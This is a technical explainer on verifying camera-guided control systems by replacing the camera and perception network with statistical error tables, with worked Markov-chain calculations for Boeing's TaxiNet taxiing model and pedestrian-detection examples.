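# Verifying camera-guided control systems with statistical models of perception error

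## Why the camera and the network are replaced by probabilities

A vision-based control system controls a machine using images from a camera. A neural network, a program trained on examples, estimates the machine's position from each image, and a controller chooses an action based on that estimate. Some cars brake for obstacles this way. Boeing has developed a similar experimental system to keep an aircraft near the painted centre-line of a taxiway.

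Formal verification uses calculations on a mathematical model, rather than trial runs, to show that a camera-guided control system stays safe, or how likely it is to. Engineers have mature methods for this when the controller receives exact measurements. Those methods mostly fail when the system includes a camera and a network, because nobody can describe these two components in a form that a verification tool can handle. One way around this is to replace both in the model with a table of how often their output is wrong, and in which direction.

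### The loop

Take the aircraft. Its true state, *s*, is its sideways distance from the centre-line (the cross-track error) together with its angle to the line (the heading error). The camera takes an image, the perception network turns the image into an estimate *ŝ* of the state, the controller turns the estimate into an action *a* such as "steer left", and the aircraft moves to a new state *s′*. Then the camera takes another image. Each action affects the next reading, which is why engineers call this a closed loop. With *e* standing for everything in the surroundings that *s* leaves out, such as light and weather, one turn of the loop is:

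- image = camera(*s*, *e*)
- *ŝ* = network(image)
- *a* = controller(*ŝ*)
- *s′* = vehicle(*s*, *a*)

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use almost the same four equations. They draw *e* at random at each step from an unknown distribution and treat the first two equations as a black box. They assume the last two are known and deterministic, so all the randomness in their loop enters through the camera.

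The controller never has access to *s*. If the network estimates that the aircraft is on the centre-line when it is four metres to the left, the controller steers straight ahead. This may do no harm, because the network may estimate the position correctly from the next image. An accident usually takes several bad estimates in an unlucky order, or one at a bad moment. Whether a moment is bad depends on how the vehicle moves, so the safety question concerns the whole loop, not just the network.

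### Where direct verification stalls

The direct approach is to model all four lines and compute every state that the loop can reach. A verifier starts from a set of possible states, works out which actions the controller could take and where they could lead, adds the resulting states to the set, and repeats. If the set never includes an unsafe state, the system is safe in every case that the model covers. This works well when the controller gets position and speed directly, and *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) lists several tools that do it. But the method needs a usable description of every component, and there is no usable formula for the camera that turns "two metres left, five degrees off" into the brightness of each pixel.

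A given *s* also doesn't correspond to a single image. Two photographs taken from the same spot at noon and at dusk differ in nearly every pixel, even though *s* is identical. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) is a partial exception. It describes a way to compute a set of images covering a continuous range of camera positions, for scenes stored as up to 750,000 soft blobs (a format called Gaussian splats). However, someone must first capture the scene in that format, along with any changes of weather and light the proof should cover.

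The more common workaround is to train a second neural network to generate images for any given state, and to verify the loop with this generator in place of the camera. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have taken this approach furthest. In one of their test cases, a simulated car must stop before an obstacle. Its state is two numbers, distance and speed, and its generated images are grey squares of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the range of starting states into 10,000 cells and reached a verdict on every one, whereas the best earlier verifier left 38% undecided. They found that 6,536 cells are safe and 3,464 contain at least one run that violates the safety requirement. Even for such a small problem, verification took 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

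More accurate perception networks can be harder to verify. On a colour version of the same problem, Akinwande and colleagues could verify 120 cells in about ten hours of computing when the network had 98,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). With a network of a different design and 1.73 million parameters, they could verify only 10 cells. The larger network was also more than twice as accurate at judging distance, so an engineer would have good reason to prefer it. Even with more computing, the guarantee would cover only the generator, and they say that no formal result ties the generator to the camera it replaces.

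The taxiing benchmark in this line of work shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. The Boeing network, TaxiNet, takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers.

Some tools verify the network by itself, without the camera. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), who organise an annual competition for these tools, still call the task an open problem. A typical competition problem is to check whether the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one image change by no more than some small amount. Proving that it does is useful, but the proof covers only images close to that one and doesn't show that the original answer was right. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024), in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, conclude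 that such methods cannot establish properties of the system as a whole.

It is also hard to specify what to prove about a perception network. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, point out that nobody can realistically define human-level recognition as a condition on pixels. "Keep five metres away from obstacles" is easy to write down, but it is a requirement on the vehicle rather than the network.

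Even a successful direct proof may not show how likely the system is to fail, which is what someone deciding whether to let the aircraft taxi wants to know. A worst-case verifier allows any image that the model can produce, at every step. If the network misreads one image in fifty in some state, the verifier has to consider the run in which that image turns up every time. It will then report "unsafe" for a system that might fail once in a million trips.

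### One random map in place of two components

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore take the first two lines of the loop together. From outside, the camera and the network form one box. A true state goes in and an estimate comes out, and because *e* varies, the same state does not always produce the same estimate. Write α(*s*, *ŝ*) for the probability that the box returns *ŝ* when the true state is *s*:

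α(*s*, *ŝ*) = Pr[ network(image) = *ŝ* ], for an image drawn at random from those that arise in state *s*.

For each *s* these probabilities add up to 1. The whole map is the perception error model, which papers often call a probabilistic abstraction of perception. If the state and the estimate can each take three values, α is a table with nine entries, regardless of the network's size. Filling it in requires labelled images and the ability to run the network on them, but no knowledge of the network's internals and no model of the camera.

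The controller and the vehicle stay in the model unchanged. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, call this division typical. Engineers divide the system this way because they can write out the controller's rules and the vehicle's motion from first principles, whereas perception depends on a large network and an uncertain world, so it has to be modeled from data.

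Joining the parts back together takes one line. For the system to go from *s* to *s′*, the network must return an estimate that leads the controller to an action that leads the vehicle to *s′*. Several estimates may do, so one adds up their probabilities. In the notation used here, the formula that Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give is:

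P(*s*, *s′*) = Σ α(*s*, *ŝ*) · [ vehicle(*s*, controller(*ŝ*)) = *s′* ], summing over all estimates *ŝ*,

where the square bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 if it does not. The images have gone. So has any information about why the network misreads a particular image, and that loss causes some trouble later.

### Markov chains, and a small one solved by hand

The numbers P(*s*, *s′*) define a Markov chain. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, and, for each state, the probabilities of where the system goes next, which add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the present state.

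The modeller marks certain states as errors, such as "off the taxiway", and makes them absorbing, so a chain that enters one stays there. Safety then becomes a reachability question about the probability of ever entering an error state. In the language of PRISM, a standard tool, this question is written P=? [ F error ], where F means "eventually". Probabilistic model checking computes the answer, exactly or to a set numerical precision. PRISM and a second tool, Storm, can do this for chains with billions of states.

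A chain with three states is small enough to work out on paper. Suppose the aircraft can be on the *centre*-line, to one *side* of it, or *off* the taxiway. The controller goes straight when the network's estimate is "centre" and steers back when it is "side". On the centre-line, going straight keeps the aircraft there, and a needless correction puts it to the side. From the side, steering back returns it to the centre-line, and going straight takes it off the taxiway. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that on the centre-line the network returns "centre" for 90% of images and "side" for 10%, and that at the side it returns "side" for 80% and "centre" for 20%. The aircraft then has a 90% chance of staying on the centre-line at each step and a 10% chance of moving to the side, and from the side it has an 80% chance of returning and a 20% chance of leaving the taxiway.

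| From | to centre | to side | to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| centre | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| side | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *c*(*n*) be the probability of leaving the taxiway within *n* steps from the centre, and *d*(*n*) the same from the side. Both are zero for *n* = 0. After that, each is an average over what the first step does:

- *c*(*n*) = 0.9 *c*(*n*−1) + 0.1 *d*(*n*−1)
- *d*(*n*) = 0.8 *c*(*n*−1) + 0.2

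For one step, *c* = 0 and *d* = 0.2. For two steps, *c* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.2, and for three, *c* = 0.038 and *d* = 0.216. For four steps, *c* = 0.9 × 0.038 + 0.1 × 0.216 = 0.0558, so an aircraft that starts on the centre-line has a 5.6% chance of leaving the taxiway within four steps.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the counters drop out of the equations. The first becomes *c* = 0.9*c* + 0.1*d*, so *c* = *d*, and the second becomes *d* = 0.8*d* + 0.2, so *d* = 1. The aircraft is therefore certain to leave the taxiway eventually, after an average of 55 steps if it starts at the centre. In any finite chain where an error is possible from every state and there is no safe state to stop in, the probability of eventual error is 1. Real trips end, and a failure probability means very little without a duration, so the analyst has to set a number of steps, as Păsăreanu and colleagues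 do, or add a state for safe arrival.

The toy chain also shows why accuracy figures for the network are a poor guide to safety. A wrong "side" on the centre-line can't put the aircraft off the taxiway in one step, but it can move the aircraft to the side, where a wrong "centre" can. The two errors therefore matter almost equally here. Halving the rate of the first, from 10% to 5%, lowers the four-step figure from 5.6% to 2.9%, and halving the rate of the second instead lowers it to 2.8%.

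Sometimes nobody can defend any probability for part of the model. Suppose the taxiway may be slippery, and that on a slippery patch steering back from the side leaves the aircraft where it is. A Markov decision process, or MDP, can give a state more than one set of transition probabilities and leave the choice between them open. A scheduler is a rule that makes the choice in each state, and the verifier looks for the scheduler with the worst outcome. In the toy case, the worst surface is always slippery. The equation for the side becomes *d*(*n*) = 0.8 *d*(*n*−1) + 0.2, and the chance of failure within four steps from the centre rises to 9.7%. So if the error table is right, that chance is between 5.6% and 9.7% whatever the surface is like. A variant, the interval MDP, also allows for uncertainty in the table by giving its entries as ranges.

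### Where the idea came from

In 2021, Badithela and colleagues showed how to turn a confusion matrix into a Markov chain. A confusion matrix is a table of how often a classifier gives each label to objects of each true kind, and developers already compute it. In their example, a car approaches a pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing, and it must stop if there is a pedestrian and keep going otherwise. Tuning the classifier to miss fewer pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for an empty pavement. No single setting was best for both requirements, so the usual advice to favour the cautious setting is not enough to choose one.

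In February 2022, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues turned the analysis into a design method in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*. The method searches for controllers that meet their requirements despite the network's errors. The 2023 taxiing study, by several of the same people, instead took a given controller and computed the probability that the aircraft would stray when using Boeing's network.

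That probability depends on the data behind the table α and on several assumptions. The table comes from a finite set of labelled images, and some states may have few of them. An aircraft's position varies continuously while the chain has finitely many cells, so the calculation treats the network's error rate as the same everywhere within a cell. The chain also draws a fresh estimate at every step, which is valid only if, given the true state, misreading one image does not make misreading the next more likely. Finally, the images must come from the conditions that the aircraft will meet. Păsăreanu and colleagues include this last point among their assumptions, stating that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test set consists of independent draws from it.

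## Estimating the error model from labelled images

To estimate α(*s*, *ŝ*), the chance that an image taken in state *s* makes the network report *ŝ*, an engineer collects images from state *s*, runs the network on them, and counts. Let C[*s*, *ŝ*] be the number of test images from state *s* that the network reads as *ŝ*. Păsăreanu and colleagues then use the estimate

α(*s*, *ŝ*) ≈ C[*s*, *ŝ*] / Σ C[*s*, *ŝ′*], summing over all readings *ŝ′* that the network can give.

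The counts C form a confusion matrix with one row for each true state and one column for each reading, so the formula divides each count by its row total. Badithela and colleagues put the true classes in the columns, and in that layout the divisor is the column total.

### The heading table

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled taxiway images. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted TaxiNet's heading estimates into three classes and got the counts below, with each count's share of its row in brackets.

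| True heading | read as straight | read as left | read as right | images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

TaxiNet classifies 70% of the headings correctly overall, but it recognises 96% of left headings and only 52% of right ones. It is strongly biased towards "left", which it also reports for 30% of the straight images and 11% of the right-heading ones. In total it reports "left" for 4,360 images, of which only 2,010 show an aircraft pointing left. A network with this bias would recognise most left headings even if it were poor at telling headings apart.

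Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may cause the asymmetry. They also remark that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as taking an aircraft on the left of the line for one on the right. This is nearly true for position, with eight such errors in the whole test set, but not for heading, where the network classified 211 right-heading images as left-heading. This heading error is serious because it can lead the controller to steer an aircraft that already points right further right.

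In the table, none of the 2,101 left-heading images was classified as "right", so the estimated probability of that error is exactly 0 and the error can't occur in the Markov chain. But a sample of this size can't rule out an error that happens once in 10,000 images.

### Which images to count

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that samples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This has to hold within each state, because each row of the table is a separate estimate.

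Because each row has its own total, the test set doesn't need to contain the different headings in the proportions that the aircraft will meet. Having three and a half times as many straight headings as right ones doesn't affect the row for right headings. But within each row, the mix of lighting and anything else that the row's label leaves out does need to match what the aircraft will meet. If half the right-heading images show dusk and the aircraft only taxies at noon, the row is wrong.

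Labelled images are not independent when many of them come from the same recording. In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) tested an object detector on 85 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and yields 40 images, so all 3,400 images came from only 85 stretches of driving. A detector that misses a half-hidden pedestrian in one image will probably miss the same pedestrian half a second later. The proportions estimated from these images can still be correct on average, but the images carry less information than 3,400 unrelated ones.

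Getting enough labelled images for every state is the hardest requirement to meet, because the states that matter most for safety are often rare. The TaxiNet test set has 4,084 images from around the centre-line but only 398 from the far left of the taxiway, where one more mistake can put the aircraft over the edge. Simulation can supply the missing data. For a model racing car that steers by laser scans, Watson and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated scans for every state on every type of track segment. However, they took the scans from a small area around one standard position per state, so the other positions in each state are untested. The resulting estimates also measure error on simulated scans, not on those from a real sensor.

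### Cutting a continuous reading into classes

TaxiNet outputs two numbers, a distance in metres and an angle in degrees, which have to be divided into classes such as "left" and "right" before anything can be counted. Watson and colleagues set the boundaries between position classes at 1.6 and 4.8 metres on either side of the line, with the taxiway ending at 8 metres. They set the boundaries between heading classes at about 11.7 degrees either way, with the permitted range ending at 35 degrees. This makes five positions and three headings, or 15 states.

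Any division into classes distorts the errors. If the aircraft is 1.5 metres right of the line, the table records an estimate of 1.7 metres right as a mistake, but an estimate of 1.5 metres left, which is three metres out, as correct. TaxiNet's average error is 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading, each a little over a third of the width of a class, so estimates must often cross a class boundary. Narrower classes would help, but they would leave fewer images per state. Halving both widths would give 60 states with an average of 185 images each.

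Whether a distortion matters depends on the controller, because a misreading that leaves the action unchanged is harmless. In the model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, the controller treats "slightly left" and "far left" alike, and likewise on the right. Merging the two left columns of the position table, and the two right columns, would therefore give the same failure probability. The rows have to stay separate, since an aircraft six metres left of the line is nearer the edge than one three metres left.

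The estimate doesn't need to have the same form as the state. Watson and colleagues allow the readings to be any finite set, so the table is a square confusion matrix only when that set equals the set of states. They point out that many networks estimate only part of the state. In the braking system that Cleaveland and colleagues study, the detector outputs only yes or no, so the table would have two columns however finely one divides the car's true state. With fewer columns, there are more images behind each entry. But the table then fits only controllers that ignore the same distinctions, and an engineer who later makes the controller react differently to "far left" has to count the images again.

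### One table for both errors, or one each

Păsăreanu and colleagues made one table for position and another for heading. To get the probability of a pair of readings they multiply:

α((*p*, *h*), (*p̂*, *ĥ*)) = α_position(*p*, *p̂*) · α_heading(*h*, *ĥ*).

Separate tables for position and heading need 25 + 9 = 34 entries, whereas a joint table over pairs needs 15 × 15 = 225. Using separate tables assumes that the network misreads headings equally often at every position, and positions equally often at every heading. It also assumes that, in any given state, misreading one does not make misreading the other more likely. Păsăreanu and colleagues say they chose separate tables for simplicity and that a joint table would be more precise.

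Watson and colleagues did count pairs, on the same Boeing images after splitting them into bright and dark ones. Their counts make it possible to test the multiplication. Take only the bright images in which the aircraft points straight ahead and the network places it on the centre-line. The heading readings for those images were:

| True position | straight | left | right | heading misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
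| on the centre-line | 964 | 44 | 30 | 7% |
| slightly left | 45 | 39 | 3 | 48% |

If multiplying were valid, the two percentages would be about the same. The second row has only 87 images, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Among the dark images, the corresponding percentages are 56% and 79%.

In 1,056 of the bright and dark images combined, the aircraft is slightly left of the line and pointing straight, but the network estimates that it is centred. In 804 of these, the network also estimates that the aircraft is pointing left. A plausible reason is that the painted line appears further right in the image both when the aircraft is left of the line and when it points left, so the network may be mistaking a difference in position for a difference in heading.

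This confusion does no harm here, because the controller steers right both for the true state, "slightly left, pointing straight", and for the misreading, "centred, pointing left". The aircraft turns the correct way even though the network is wrong about both numbers. The separate tables miss this almost entirely. They give the reading "left" a probability of 30% in this state, whereas the images give 76%, so they make the controller look much more likely to carry straight on. The separate tables are therefore too pessimistic in this state, but whether they make the failure probability of the whole system too high or too low depends on the other 14 states.

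Given the size of that discrepancy, the joint table looks like the better choice whenever there are enough images. With 11,108 images, each row averages 740, spread over 15 possible readings. Splitting the images by lighting roughly halves that average. Many of the table's entries will be zeros or single-digit counts.

### Detectors, and the price of a false alarm

Many perception networks report which objects are in view rather than measuring a position. One example is the network in the 2021 study by Badithela and colleagues, where the car must stop for a pedestrian and for nothing else. The road has 65 cells, and the stopping place is just before cell 57. The car mustn't stop earlier, and its speed can change by only one unit per step.

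One case in the paper is easy to work out by hand. In the paper's table, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as nothing with probability 3/15. Suppose the car starts at its top speed of ten, with just enough road to stop if it brakes at all ten steps. The controller also slows down for other objects, so at each of the first nine steps the classifier can output either "pedestrian" or "object", which has a combined probability of 12/15. At the last step it must output "pedestrian". The chance of stopping in time is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.)

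Developers usually describe a classifier by its recall and precision instead of a table. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that it labels as pedestrians, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. These two numbers don't determine a three-by-three table, so Badithela and colleagues fill in the rest with a rule. For recall *r* and precision *p*, they set the false-alarm rate for each of the two other kinds of pavement to half of *r*(1/*p* − 1). At 90% recall and 90% precision, the classifier then labels 5% of the pavements without a pedestrian as having one. At 99% recall and 60% precision, it mislabels 33% of them. The rule assumes that the three kinds of pavement are equally common. It needs an assumption about this because precision depends on how common pedestrians are, while the entries of the error model don't.

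This explains why the car that rarely misses a pedestrian stops so often when none is there. False alarms are also more likely to cause an unnecessary stop when there is an object ahead than when the pavement is empty. The controller slows the car to a crawl for an object, and at that speed a single false "pedestrian" detection at the wrong moment is enough to stop it.

### Tables that change with distance

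The 2021 model uses the same table for the car's whole approach to the crossing, although a detector is presumably more accurate at five metres than at fifty. In 2023 Badithela and colleagues grouped the test objects by distance into ten-metre bands and made a table for each band. At every step, the Markov chain uses the table for the car's current distance.

One evaluation used YOLOv3, an image-based detector trained on a different set of images. It found only 31 of the 152 pedestrians within ten metres. With the same detector, replacing the single pooled table with separate tables for each distance range roughly doubled the computed probability that the car meets its requirements at low speeds.

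A later thesis chapter by Badithela, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeats the exercise with a better detector that works on laser scans. Dividing the chapter's counts by their column totals gives the share of objects that the detector labelled correctly:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10 m | 64% | 90% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 86% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 77% |
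| 31–40 m | 60% | 69% |
| 41–50 m | no data | 62% |
| all distances | 63% | 76% |

For other objects, the pooled figure is too low near the car and too high far away. For pedestrians, it is about right at every distance, so splitting them by distance gains very little and leaves less data for each estimate. An engineer has to make the split at least once to know which case applies. The "no data" entry is another instance of the "every state" problem, because the estimator has no counts to divide.

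Cleaveland and colleagues object that the distance tables don't account for the limited number of images or for changes within a band, so a system could pass the check without being safe. The objection is fair. Badithela and colleagues describe their results as "less conservative", but that is an improvement only if the earlier figure was too cautious.

### Counting facts instead of objects

If four pedestrians are waiting and the detector finds only one, an ordinary confusion matrix records three misses, even though the car stops as it should. Badithela and colleagues therefore propose a proposition-labelled confusion matrix, whose labels are based on the facts that the controller uses. In their example, these are "there is a pedestrian" and "there is another object", which give four possible labels: neither, only the first, only the second, or both. Each image counts once per distance band,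 however many people it shows.

For objects within ten metres, YOLOv3 found 20% of individual pedestrians. Counting by facts, it got the label right in 22 of the 81 images that showed only pedestrians, or 27%. For other objects, the figure rises from 20% to 34%. Counting by facts also avoids the assumption that the detector misses each object independently. An ordinary table needs that assumption to handle several objects, because their detection probabilities have to be multiplied, but it is hard to believe for two people standing behind the same van.

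Checking facts over a whole distance band can overstate how well the detector performs. The laser scanner in the thesis chapter sees all the way round the car. If one pedestrian waits at the crossing and another stands behind the car at a similar distance, detecting only the one behind counts as a success, because "there is a pedestrian" is true. Badithela warns in the chapter of "overly relaxed guarantees", and so divides each band into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and checks the facts in each patch. Within ten metres, the detector's success rate for the label "pedestrian only" is 72% when counted by band and 65% when counted by patch. The rate for individual pedestrians is 64%. The computed probability of stopping correctly with patches also lies between the results of the other two methods.

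The right patch size depends on what the planner distinguishes so, as with merged columns, the perception team can't finish its table until it knows how the controller works. A new controller may also need new labels.

### Formulas in place of tables

A table treats each of its rows as unrelated to the others. That wastes data if the error rate changes smoothly, and the alternative is to assume a formula and fit a few numbers to all the images at once. For a detector, the usual choice is a logistic curve,

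probability of detection at distance *d* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b·d*))),

which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as *d* grows, at a rate set by *b*. Cleaveland and colleagues fit curves of this family to estimate how detection changes inside a cell.

A curve with two parameters closely reproduces the laser detector's five figures for "other objects". If each band is represented by its midpoint, the curve through the first and last figures (*a* = 2.41, *b* = 0.043 per metre) predicts 85%, 79% and 71% for the three bands in between, where the counts give 86%, 77% and 69%. However, two of the three predictions are too high, which would make a safety calculation too optimistic.

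The main danger of using a formula is that it gives a detection rate for any distance, even where there are no data. The same curve predicts that the detector will still find 46% of objects at 60 metres, but according to the thesis chapter, this detector outputs nothing beyond 50 metres. In a table, an empty row would at least make the missing data obvious.

For a network that measures something, the natural formula describes the size of the error. Research on self-driving cars mostly uses "perception error model" in this sense. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and Cherian, 2020) proposed injecting such errors into driving simulations to find out which ones change the car's behaviour. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) writes the perceived world as the true world plus an error, and replaces the earlier paper's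 hand-made errors with ones fitted to data. The error covers missed and falsely detected objects, wrong labels, wrong measurements such as position or size, and how all of these change over time. The model is used to generate test drives rather than compute a failure probability, so nothing has to be divided into cells.

The simplest version for a single measurement is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose centre and width depend on the state:

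*ŝ* = *s* + *b*(*s*) + *σ*(*s*) · *w*,

where *b*(*s*) is the average error in state *s*, *σ*(*s*) is the standard deviation (the typical spread around that average), and *w* is a random number from the standard bell curve. People often leave out *b* and fit only the width. The TaxiNet counts show why this is risky. Of the 2,693 images taken slightly left of the centre-line, the network placed 63% across the class boundary, on the centre-line or beyond it. A bell curve centred on the true position puts at most half of the readings across any boundary that the aircraft hasn't itself crossed, so no choice of width can reproduce that figure. On the right-hand side only 34% of the readings cross over, which means that a single *b* for the whole taxiway won't do either.

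A Gaussian error model also cannot represent a failure to detect anything. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a Markov chain that switches between modes. In the simplest case there are two modes, one in which the measurement arrives and one in which it doesn't. The amount of Gaussian noise depends on the mode, not on the car's position. A second paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), adds a bias of limited size.

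These restrictions let Yan and colleagues analyse the loop with algebra instead of a model checker. For a car with linear equations of motion, they give a condition under which the average squared deviation from the intended state eventually stays below a fixed bound *M*, and they turn the search for a good controller into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. They apply the method to a car that keeps its distance from the one in front. The method needs no cells, but its guarantee differs from the Markov chain's. Once the average squared deviation is at most *M*, the chance of being more than *r* away from the intended state at any given moment is at most *M*/*r*². This does not bound the chance of straying that far at some point during the trip.

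## The taxiing aircraft worked through as a Markov chain

Computing a failure probability from the TaxiNet tables also requires a controller and a rule for how the aircraft moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues added both in a paper for the 2023 Computer Aided Verification conference, and several later papers reuse their model. The model describes an early prototype. When the study appeared, Boeing was retraining the network using the confusion matrices as feedback, and cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities.

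TaxiNet has 24 layers, including five convolution layers, which pick out local patterns in the image, and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons. The Markov chain does not represent any of these layers.

### The controller and the motion

The chain has 15 true states, one for each pair of position and heading classes. Boeing asked for two safety properties. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre-line, where the taxiway ends, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from the line, because steering back would be hard. TaxiNet's outputs always fall within these limits, so no output can indicate either failure. The aircraft can still fail in the model, because the motion rule determines where it goes.

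The controller has three actions, and it chooses one from the two readings:

| Position reading | heading read as left | heading read as straight | heading read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| on the line | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| right of the line | go straight | turn left | turn left |

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, print the motion rules as a list of cases, and the cases reduce to two additions. Number the positions from −2 (far left) to 2 (far right), and write −1, 0 and 1 for a left, straight or right heading and for a left turn, no turn or a right turn. If *p* is the position, *h* the heading and *a* the action, then

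- new heading *h′* = *h* + *a*
- new position *p′* = *p* + *h′*

An action turns the aircraft by at most one heading class, and the aircraft then moves one position class in the direction it now points. The aircraft has turned too far if *h′* is below −1 or above 1, and it has left the taxiway if *p′* is below −2 or above 2. The model doesn't include speed.

With correct readings, this controller never fails. In the worst case on the left, the aircraft starts at the far left and points further left. It turns right, so that it points straight, then turns right again, which brings it to "slightly left" and pointing right. It then goes straight to reach the centre-line and turns left to line up. From every one of the 15 states, the aircraft is centred and straight after at most four decisions. Păsăreanu and colleagues checked the controller with a model checker before they considered any perception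 errors, and found no failure. This order is sensible because training the network can't fix a controller that fails even with perfect readings.

So every failure in the chain comes from a misreading, partly because the model assumes exact, deterministic motion. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reuses the taxiing model with an aircraft that doesn't always move as commanded. It sets the probability that the motion succeeds to 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 into two equal parts.

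### One cycle in PRISM

A PRISM model consists of variables and commands. Each command has a condition and a list of updates with their probabilities. With words in place of the model's number codes, the command that reads a straight heading looks like this:

`if the next job is perception and heading = straight: 0.675 → read straight, 0.304 → read left, 0.021 → read right`

The three probabilities are the first row of the heading table. The other rows, and the rows of the position table, become commands in the same way.

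PRISM carries out one command at a time, so a cycle of the loop takes several PRISM steps. A variable called the program counter records which job comes next. In the version by Watson and colleagues there are three:

1. **Perception.** The model looks at the true state, draws a reading from the matching row of the error table and stores it.
2. **Decision.** The model looks only at the stored reading and sets the action.
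3. **Motion.** The model looks at the true state and the action, and sets the new true state.

Only the first job involves chance. The model stores the reading so that the decision command uses it instead of the true state, which the real controller never has.

In the published listings, position code 0 is the centre, 1 is left, 2 is right, 3 is further left and 4 is further right, so the codes do not run in order from left to right. A code of −1 means the aircraft is off the taxiway.

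The three steps can be merged again for a calculation on paper. The 15 possible pairs of readings lead to only three actions, so the merged chain has at most three arrows out of each state.

### Two failures by hand

The aircraft starts centred and straight, as in the study, so the correct action is to go straight. TaxiNet places a centred aircraft on the line in 84% of images, to the right of it in 15% and to the left in 1%.

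The controller turns right by mistake if the network classifies the aircraft as centred and pointing left, which has probability 0.84 × 0.304 = 0.255. It also turns right if the network classifies the aircraft as to the left and pointing straight or left, which adds about 0.011 and brings the total probability of a mistaken right turn to 0.266.

The aircraft turns left by mistake when it reads its state as "centred, pointing right" (probability 0.018), or its position as to the right and its heading as straight or right (probability 0.103), for a total of 0.121. Mistaken right turns therefore come mostly from misread headings, and mistaken left turns mostly from misread positions. In the remaining 61% of cases, the aircraft correctly goes straight.

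No single mistake can cause a failure from this starting state. The quickest way to turn too far is to turn right twice. After the first mistake the aircraft is slightly right of the line and points right, and the controller will turn right again if the network reads "centred, pointing left". The network places an aircraft in this position on the centre-line in 34% of cases and reads a right heading as left in 10.7%, so the combined probability is about 0.037. Then

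0.266 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0098,

or 0.98%. Turning left twice adds less than 0.002%, because the test set contains no left heading that TaxiNet read as right. The aircraft can only repeat the left turn if the network puts it on the wrong side of the line and also reads its heading as straight.

Leaving the taxiway takes at least three decisions, since the aircraft moves at most one position class at a time. On the right-hand side the path is:

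| Decision | True state | Mistaken action | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centred, straight | turn right | 0.266 |
| 2 | slightly right, pointing right | go straight | 0.20 |
| 3 | far right, pointing right | go straight | 0.17 |

The 0.20 in the second row is again the sum of the probabilities of two misreadings, 0.34 × 0.377 = 0.13 for "centred, pointing straight" and 0.66 × 0.107 = 0.07 for "right of the line, pointing left". Multiplying the probabilities in the three rows gives 0.90%. Adding the matching path on the left brings the probability of leaving the taxiway within three decisions to 0.91%.

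The two sides differ so much because of TaxiNet's bias towards "left". The next decision straightens the aircraft with probability 97% after a mistaken left turn, but 76% after a mistaken right turn. An engineer could therefore start by collecting more images of aircraft that point right.

### Longer horizons

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot both failure probabilities against a constant *N* that limits the length of the run. A model with a given *N* allows *N* − 1 moves. Carrying the hand calculation forward through their published listing gives these values:

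| *N* | Decisions | Turned too far | Off the taxiway | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.98% | 0 | 0.98% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.7% | 0.91% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 8.6% | 7.1% | 16% |
| 30 | 29 | about 25% | about 21% | about 46% |

The run ends at the first failure, so the two columns can be added. After the first few decisions, the risk settles at about 2.2% per decision for aircraft that have not yet failed.

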